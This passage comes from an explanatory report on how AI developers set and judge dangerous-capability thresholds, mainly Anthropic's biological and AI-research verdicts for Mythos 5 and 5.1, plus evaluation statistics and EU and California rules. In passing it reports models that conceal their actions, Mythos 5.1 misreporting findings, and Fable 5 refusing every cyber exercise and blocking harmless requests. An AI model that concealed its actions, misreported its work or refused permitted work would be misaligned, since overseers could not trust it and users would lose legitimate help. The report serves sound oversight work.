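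The thresholds had changed too. The old threshold for AI research was automating an entry-level researcher's work, and Anthropic had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had reached it. The rewritten policy has two criteria in this area. One covers models that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive systems, and that are moderately able to act independently and conceal what they do. Anthropic believes that several past models would meet it. The other, which Anthropic applied to Mythos 5, concerns replaced researchers or dramatic acceleration.

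Recent models were therefore above the first threshold and, in Anthropic's judgement, below the second. The rewrite made the classification easier without adding any evidence about what the models could do. It can still be an improvement if the new thresholds match the danger better. But verdicts from before and after the change are not directly comparable, because they rest on different thresholds.

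The new threshold became harder to judge. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, released in September, Anthropic noted that it had been less confident in its August risk report than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests were saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. Its investor filing showed that by November it considered the threshold met, based on a forecast.

### Two biological thresholds with opposite defaults

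Anthropic's current policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and users with a basic technical background. CB-2 covers new weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists, for every step from designing a weapon to deploying it.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability, though it says it is difficult to be fully confident about this. It did not base the decision on scores alone. On one of two long virology tasks, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below some earlier models and below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. The model had written shorter answers and skipped small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not take the lower score as a real loss of ability, and kept the stronger safeguards.

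For CB-2, it concluded that Mythos 5 was below the threshold but close to it. Three months later, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

| | Mythos 5, June 2026 | Mythos 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning exercise in plant biology | Two of three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams | Two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams, but graders couldn't reliably tell their work apart |
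| Design and analysis of RNA sequences | One of eight attempts beat the best human design | One attempt beat the best human predictions |
| Main weaknesses | Few original ideas, poor strategic judgement | The same, plus misreported findings and badly calibrated technical detail |
| Verdict on CB-2 | Not crossed, but much less clear than before | Not crossed |

The planning exercise with Mythos 5 was Anthropic's strongest piece of evidence for CB-2. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI models and had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

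Six teams are too few to establish that the model removed the specialists' advantage. If generalists and specialists were equally good, two generalist teams would take the top two places 20% of the time by luck. Anthropic also had no teams working without the model, so the size of the original gap is unknown. Still, the second exercise, with different numbers of teams, again showed little difference. Together, the results make it plausible that the model can replace some specialist knowledge in planning.

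The evidence that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 came mainly from people who tried to plan attacks with the model. Five three-person teams took part in a trial, and every plan had at least one critical gap. Reviewers found that the model mostly recombined published ideas, presented optimistic plans, and sometimes carried out a request even after noticing a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test whether the biological designs would work. It gave less weight to impressive test results because models often do worse in ordinary use.

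For Mythos 5.1, the red-teamers tested an earlier version with fewer refusals. Anthropic suspected that the weaknesses found were more pronounced in that version than in the released model, which modestly lowered its confidence in the evidence. If Anthropic was right, the tests made the released model look less capable than it is.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to cross CB-2. They were less satisfied with how Anthropic had reached its verdict, which depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts. Only three had rated the model's help with chemical weapons. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it zero on a scale from 0 to 4. With so few raters, replacing one could noticeably change the result.

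The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had not drawn out the model's full ability on the RNA task. The model could use one million tokens, which cost about $50, while human participants had two to three hours of expert time. A larger budget might have raised the model's score. A higher score probably wouldn't have changed the verdict, because Anthropic considers the task necessary but not sufficient for CB-2 and based its conclusion on weaknesses in judgement and originality. The reviewers also wanted outsiders to check the unpublished evidence.

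Anthropic restricted the models' biological abilities despite its verdict. In Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, filters send requests about advanced biology to a weaker model, and only vetted users get the full capability. Anthropic admitted in its launch post that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. It later applied the same restrictions to Mythos 5.1.

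These restrictions protect more against misuse by ordinary users than against theft. Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's unrestricted biological capabilities, for example by stealing the model's files.

### Why "not crossed" is the easier verdict

Anthropic placed the burden of proof on opposite sides in its two biological verdicts. For CB-1, it assumes that a strong model has the capability unless good evidence shows otherwise. For CB-2, it pointed to missing abilities and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

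Critics of thresholds like CB-2 argue that their definition favours a conclusion of "not crossed". The threshold describes a model that can help a team through the whole process of making and using a new weapon, and no developer can ethically test that process from start to finish. Evaluators need evidence about every part of the process to conclude that a model crosses the threshold, but they can conclude that it doesn't by pointing to one part that is missing or uncertain. Honest evaluators can therefore keep reaching "not crossed" while the evidence of danger accumulates.

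Suppose a model needs ten abilities to be dangerous and has all of them, but each test detects its ability only 90% of the time. If the tests are independent, all ten come out positive only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). An evaluator who requires ten positive results before calling the model dangerous would wrongly clear it 65% of the time.

A good reply to this argument is that one impossible step stops an attack. Evaluators look for bottlenecks for this reason, and a developer that ignored them would raise many false alarms.

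Its force depends on whether the attacker has another way to complete the step. Someone with an undergraduate degree might not notice a ruinous error in a calculation, but CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams, which could include people who would notice it. Anthropic expects Mythos 5 to speed up such teams and materially increase their chances of success. Suppose a model raises a team's chance of making a new weapon from 5% to 15% (invented figures). If the team still needs its specialist, the model has not crossed CB-2 despite the added danger. The threshold depends on whether the model can replace scarce expertise, so it misses much of the harm the model could do by making that expertise more productive.

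### Intermediate warning levels

One proposal is to keep the high thresholds and add warning levels below them. Each level would apply to one bottleneck and be based on something evaluators can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. Once a model reached a level, its developer would have to apply particular safeguards or justify not applying them.

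For CB-2, a first level might apply when generalists using the model plan as well as specialists using the same model. A second might apply when the generalists can also recognise and correct the model's errors without expert help. These levels are illustrative, since the proposal doesn't define any. Mythos 5 would plausibly have reached the first. Anthropic did restrict the model's biological abilities, but at its own discretion. Under the proposal, everyone would have known in advance what result required the restriction.

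A warning level of this kind can be as hard to resolve as a higher threshold if its tests are poor. Anthropic's policy in 2025 included a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have its Level 3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that point, well before it could automate a researcher's job. But Claude Opus 4 scored above the threshold on one checkpoint test and below it on the other.

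More levels also mean more chances of a false alarm and more tests to pay for. If developers choose levels because they are easy to measure, they may neglect more important bottlenecks that are harder to measure. Time saved is easy to measure, for example, but a model could cut a month of planning to two days without making an attack more likely if the attacker's real obstacle is growing the virus. Each warning level therefore needs its own argument linking the measurement to the harm.

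Early warnings could also make the highest threshold seem more distant. After a company has passed three warning levels without incident, its managers may treat the fourth as another formality. The proposal is most convincing where each level triggers a modest safeguard suited to its bottleneck, such as a filter on one kind of request. A full set of emergency measures would be hard to defend on evidence about a single step.

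### Precaution, false alarms and eroded thresholds

A company that applies safeguards whenever it is unsure avoids most cases of releasing a dangerous model without them, but its filters also block users' legitimate work. Fable 5, for example, refused every cyber exercise that Kassianik and colleagues gave it. People also take the warning less seriously if every new model carries it.

Making a threshold matter less can do more harm than an occasional false alarm. If managers move the line after seeing a score, they can clear almost any model. The invented company could return to the 40% line it rejected after its pilot, which would put its 16 successes well below the line. New evidence could justify a change, for instance if a separate trial showed that security staff stop four intrusions in five instead of two in three. The company should then publish the verdicts under both the old and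 new lines.

The company also has to decide whether to keep testing after it applies the safeguards. Suppose the safeguards cost $40,000 a month and the company expects to replace the model in six months. The larger evaluation would take about five of those months and cost $381,600. If it showed that the model didn't need the safeguards, the company could switch them off for the remaining month and save $40,000. For this model alone, the evaluation would cost more than nine times what it could save, so the company will probably keep the originally temporary safeguards until it replaces the model. The new networks are worth building only if the company can use them to test several later models before models become too capable for them.

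## Fixing thresholds in advance and letting outsiders check them

The invented company's score of 16 out of 56 is easy to argue about. An engineer who wants to release the model might point out that two of the networks it solved were unusually easy. A colleague who wants to hold it back might reply that it nearly solved three others. Both could be right, but neither would have looked for these details if the model had scored 5. To keep such arguments from deciding the result, evaluators should write down the pass/fail thresholds, the number of tasks and the response to an unclear score before the run.

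If managers can move a threshold after seeing the score, its real error rates will differ from the stated ones. The company treats 17 or more successes as cause for concern, and a model with a true success rate of 40% has a 5% chance of scoring below that. Suppose the managers would explain away a score of 17, 18 or 19 but not 20. Their real threshold is then 20, and the same model has a 22% chance of scoring below it. The higher threshold also reduces false alarms for a model with a true rate of 20%, from about 4% to 0.5%. Managers who prefer those error rates can openly set the threshold at 20 in advance. If they decide only after seeing the score, they will report a 5% risk of missing the 40% model when the real risk is 22%.

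Leaving the sample size open has a similar effect. If the company reruns the test on 56 new networks whenever the first result is bad, and reports only the second result, the model with a true rate of 40% passes about 10% of the time. The company should plan any second run in advance and count the results of both.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) warn in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* that developers may dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal, especially when a deadline is tight. The company could have prevented this by deciding in advance how to respond to an unclear score, with a rule such as "If the score is between 12 and 16, we release with the stronger safeguards and test 60 more networks."

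Advance commitments also help people who disagree about AI to agree on a policy. In his talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), argues that someone who thinks dangerous capabilities are decades away can accept a strict rule because they expect it never to apply. Painter has also seen such rules lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, since managers realise that unfinished safeguards could delay a new model. He advises many of these companies, so he is well placed to notice this, but he offers no figures.

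Kaur compares AI testing with medicine, where disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to require trials that are large enough and registered beforehand. She wants developers to register the harms they will test for, the rates they aim to detect, their sampling method and their decision rule. Anthropic did part of this when it registered two warning signs before its expert trial in virology.

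Ziosi and colleagues describe a tension in risk-management standards, which ask organisations to set objectives early and also to keep revising them. With a technology that changes this fast, it is hard to say when a developer knows enough to commit itself. A plan fixed in advance can still allow for what evaluators learn during a test. The invented company, for example, could state that it will drop any network on which the reference solution fails, and have someone who hasn't seen the model's results run that check. It could then remove faulty networks without being able to choose which to drop based on the model's results.

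### Verdicts without a stated line

In the first half of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results to support their claims that models lacked certain dangerous capabilities. Critics who read the reports found that the companies mostly didn't say what results would have changed their conclusions.

| Developer and subject | Conclusion | Results reported | What was missing |
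|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology | Models were close to giving novices meaningful help | o3 did well on one test and matched or beat experts on three others | The scores that would mean the model had got there |
| Google DeepMind, biology | Gemini 2.5 Pro did not consistently get users past the key bottlenecks | Six multiple-choice tests | Human scores, and whether an expert-level model would still count as safe |
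| OpenAI, cyber | Models did not succeed sufficiently at professional-level hacking challenges | Deep Research, an OpenAI research agent, solved 70% without internet access | What share would be sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | No dangerous capability | Fairly low scores | Any threshold |
| Anthropic, cyber | Claude Opus 4 was not catastrophically risky | "Generally higher" performance than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks | The scores themselves, and a threshold |

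The low scores made Google DeepMind's cyber conclusion plausible even without a threshold. Anthropic's conclusion was harder to assess, because Sonnet 3.7 had already completed two of the three networks. Other companies published less. Meta, for example, said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cyber capabilities but didn't release the results.

The rule for counting attempts was often as unsettled as the threshold itself. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. Almost any threshold between those figures would have given the same model opposite verdicts. Elicitation also made a large difference. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for an older Claude model and 0.24 for its successor, while METR had measured 0.51 for the older one, though Anthropic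 cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

A developer that distrusts its test can say so beforehand and set a high threshold, such as 90%. One defence of the companies is that high scores on short tests mean little, because the tests don't require a model to remember and learn over weeks of work. This is a good argument for requiring very high scores before calling a model dangerous, but it doesn't excuse failing to set a threshold.

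Others questioned the criticism. Someone has to decide what a good evaluation is, and the critics had no agreed standard either. It is also unclear how much the results influence companies' decisions or help governments. The critics' main request is still reasonable despite these doubts, because it takes little work. A company can explain in a paragraph how it interprets its results and what would change its mind, while better elicitation takes engineers and computing power.

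Painter drew a related distinction between exploring what a model can do and establishing an upper limit on its ability. To establish a limit, evaluators must give the model harder and harder tasks until it fails, and then argue that the failures matter. He worried that companies' public statements treat exploration as if it had established a limit, and that nobody with enough expertise reads the reports closely. He wanted regular peer review of the tests and of the companies' interpretations, and cited a colleague's critique of OpenAI's biology evaluations as an example. The outside reviewers of Claude Mythos 5.1 later did this kind of work, though only on the public evidence.

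### What experts wanted and what developers fear

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts how thresholds should work. In autumn 2024, they invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and 166 took part. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
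|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be quantitative or semi-quantitative | 0.62 |
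| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The first statement got the most support and the last got the least. Participants cared much more about outside verification than about whether a threshold was a number. But an outsider can check whether a count of successes meets a numerical threshold more easily than whether a model's help was "meaningful".

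A company that sets its own threshold, runs the test and interprets the score has a conflict of interest, because it earns the revenue if the model stays below the threshold. In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, people from the private sector agreed less strongly that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, with an average score of 0.5 compared with 1.33 for everyone else. But all the private-sector averages in the survey are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that they may be based on as few as 12 people.

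More fundamentally, the survey didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that its questions may have implied they are. Some participants doubted this in their comments. Participants as a whole were neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because nobody can estimate the risks reliably.

Developers have reasons for wanting secrecy and flexibility. Details of a biology test could help an attacker, and Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will be decisive. Painter adds that companies ask whether the required security is commercially viable, since a 30-person start-up might have to stop its research to implement it. Companies also worry about being bound by their own rules while less careful competitors release equally dangerous models. Early proposals for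 such policies included an escape clause that let a company in this position continue if it told the authorities that it considered the overall risk intolerable and pressed for government action.

The argument from hazardous details justifies hiding the tasks from the public, but not hiding the thresholds from everyone. A company can give a regulator or an outside evaluator a dated copy of its plan before running the evaluation, and the evaluator can later confirm that the company followed it. Kaur similarly proposes that independent bodies keep test sets under controlled access. The argument from immature science is stronger, because fixing a bad threshold in advance doesn't make it better. It supports revising thresholds between models, with an explanation, but not after a model's score has come in.

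### What the rules require

The European Union's rules come closest to requiring an advance commitment. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice to comply with them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the Code must adopt a safety framework that describes and justifies their criteria for acceptable risk, including risk tiers. They must say in general terms which safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached. They must confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. If they change it, they must record how and why, with a version number and a date.

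According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities. Companies define them beforehand, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before deciding on a release, but each company still chooses how much risk it accepts. The Code doesn't prevent a company from choosing too high a threshold, so the invented company could set its line of concern at 40% if it did so in time and justified it.

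Weak justifications will go unchallenged unless the AI Office, the EU body that receives the frameworks, challenges them. The experts who led the drafting wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and urged faster hiring at higher pay. The public will see much less than the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains that companies publish only high-level summaries, and only when these are needed to reduce risks, and that models classed as "similarly safe or safer" are exempt. Companies must keep detailed records for at least ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct an old decision.

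The Code asks signatories for effort in proportion to the risk. They accept that they will often have to use state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule the risk out. They run lighter, often automated tests at points they define in advance, such as a certain amount of training computation, and a full assessment before release. This resembles the staged testing that saves the invented company money. The Code also calls for "adequate resources", which a company and a regulator could easily interpret differently. The sample-size calculation would make this term more precise by giving the number of tasks needed for a stated threshold.

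Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes California's SB 53 as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. Since January 1, 2026, it has required the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and share their assessments of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a framework must describe how the company defines the thresholds it uses to assess whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The company must update the framework at least once a year and whenever it makes a material modification. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) says that violations carry civil penalties.

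Requiring companies to describe their thresholds gives critics something to quote, but it doesn't determine how low the thresholds should be. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, preferred New York's RAISE Act for this reason. The version New York's legislature first passed required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The group also wanted federal agencies to be able to set formal standards. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York has since finalized the act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

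A duty like the one in the original bill would let a court find a company at fault even if it had followed its own lenient thresholds. But "unreasonable" is no more precise than "significant", so a company wouldn't know before a release which score would satisfy a judge. A written test plan would help both sides, since the company could use it to show that it had chosen its thresholds for good reasons and kept to them.

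Compliance alone proves little about safety. METR (2025) published a safety framework template based mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, but warned that it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

### A form for reporting results

Kaur proposes a standard form for developers to complete for each kind of harm and each model. She designed it for red-team tests that find no harmful answers, but most of its fields suit capability tests too. The table shows how the invented company could fill in the main fields.

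| Field | The invented company's entry |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Criminals with a stolen login use the model to reach a company's central servers |
| Procedure | The model works alone, with 50 million tokens per attempt |
| Unit and number of trials | 56 networks |
| Successes | 16, at the first attempt |
| Attempts per task, and how similar their outcomes are | 5, with an assumed ρ of 0.5 |
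| Upper bound on the true rate | About 40%, with 95% confidence |
| Smallest difference the test could detect, fixed in advance | 20% against 40%, with 95% power |
| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | 50 to 1 |
| Odds of danger before the test | 1 to 4 |
| Likelihood ratio needed for release without safeguards | 0.08 or lower |
| Likelihood ratio obtained | 0.66 (for 40% against 20%) |
| How often the test detects a model known to be dangerous, and a safe one | Unknown; skilled people eventually succeeded on 13 of 20 networks |
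| Claim the result supports | The true success rate on networks like these is below about 40% |

The table shows that the test didn't provide enough evidence to release the model without safeguards, but it contains nothing that would help anyone break into a network. The entry for detection rates also shows that the company has never run its test on a model known to have the capability.

Other fields cover how closely the test resembles real use, whether the results hold for unfamiliar kinds of attack, and whether the harm may be too rare for any practical test to rule out.

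Developers already have most of these numbers when they finish a test, but few publish them. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, including the old model card for Claude 2, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the disclosures reported how similar the trials were. She also wants independent evaluators to judge whether a test's design could support the claim. This review can happen before the model is finished, so it wouldn't use up the short period in which outside evaluators have access.

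### How gaps in testing delay detection

A well-documented test still can't detect a crossing if nobody runs it, or if its tasks stop short of what new models can do. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of this problem. They place dangers on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. Each level has a test sensitivity, or how readily the available tests would reveal a danger of that level. AI systems move up the scale over time, and evaluators estimate the danger as the highest level any test has detected.

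If the sensitivity is constant within each stretch of the scale, the probability that evaluators never notice the crossing is

exp(−(sensitivity × length of stretch, added up from the threshold to the top of the scale)).

With a constant sensitivity of 0.5 from 5 to 10, this is exp(−2.5), or about 8%. When evaluators do notice the crossing, they are on average about 1.5 levels late. If AI developers take two months to advance one level (an invented figure), the delay is three months.

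Now suppose evaluators run out of money for new tests, and the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The probability of missing the crossing becomes

exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)) = exp(−0.9) ≈ 41%.

Tests four times as sensitive up to level 6 would bring it back down to about 9%, and tests that keep the original sensitivity of 0.5 up to level 8 would reduce it to about 18%.

In this model, the chance of ever noticing that systems have crossed the threshold depends only on the total amount of testing above it, but the delay before noticing depends on which levels are tested. If the threshold is level 5 and nobody tests between levels 5 and 6, evaluators can't discover the crossing until systems are at least one level past it, however good the later tests are.

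The percentages are illustrative because Bova and colleagues could not work out the sensitivity of real evaluations. Their model also leaves out false alarms and puts all dangers on one scale, although a real AI model can be good at hacking and poor at biology. But tests do become scarcer at high levels, as the shortage of very long tasks in METR's January 2026 suite showed. Bova and colleagues expect competition to make such gaps worse, because developers hurry to release AI models and have less time to build tests for the next ones.

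Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests close to what current models can do and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who spend everything on the first kind fall behind when capabilities jump, while those who test only at a distant threshold don't see models approaching it. They also advise registering new tests near the threshold with two predictions of the results, one if current estimates of the danger are right and one if they are too low.

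The invented company has such a gap. All its test networks are meant to take a professional about one working day, so if it later adds a threshold for intrusions that take a week, its present test won't detect when a model crosses it. The EU Code's requirement to estimate when a model will reach the next tier would give the company a deadline for preparing harder networks.
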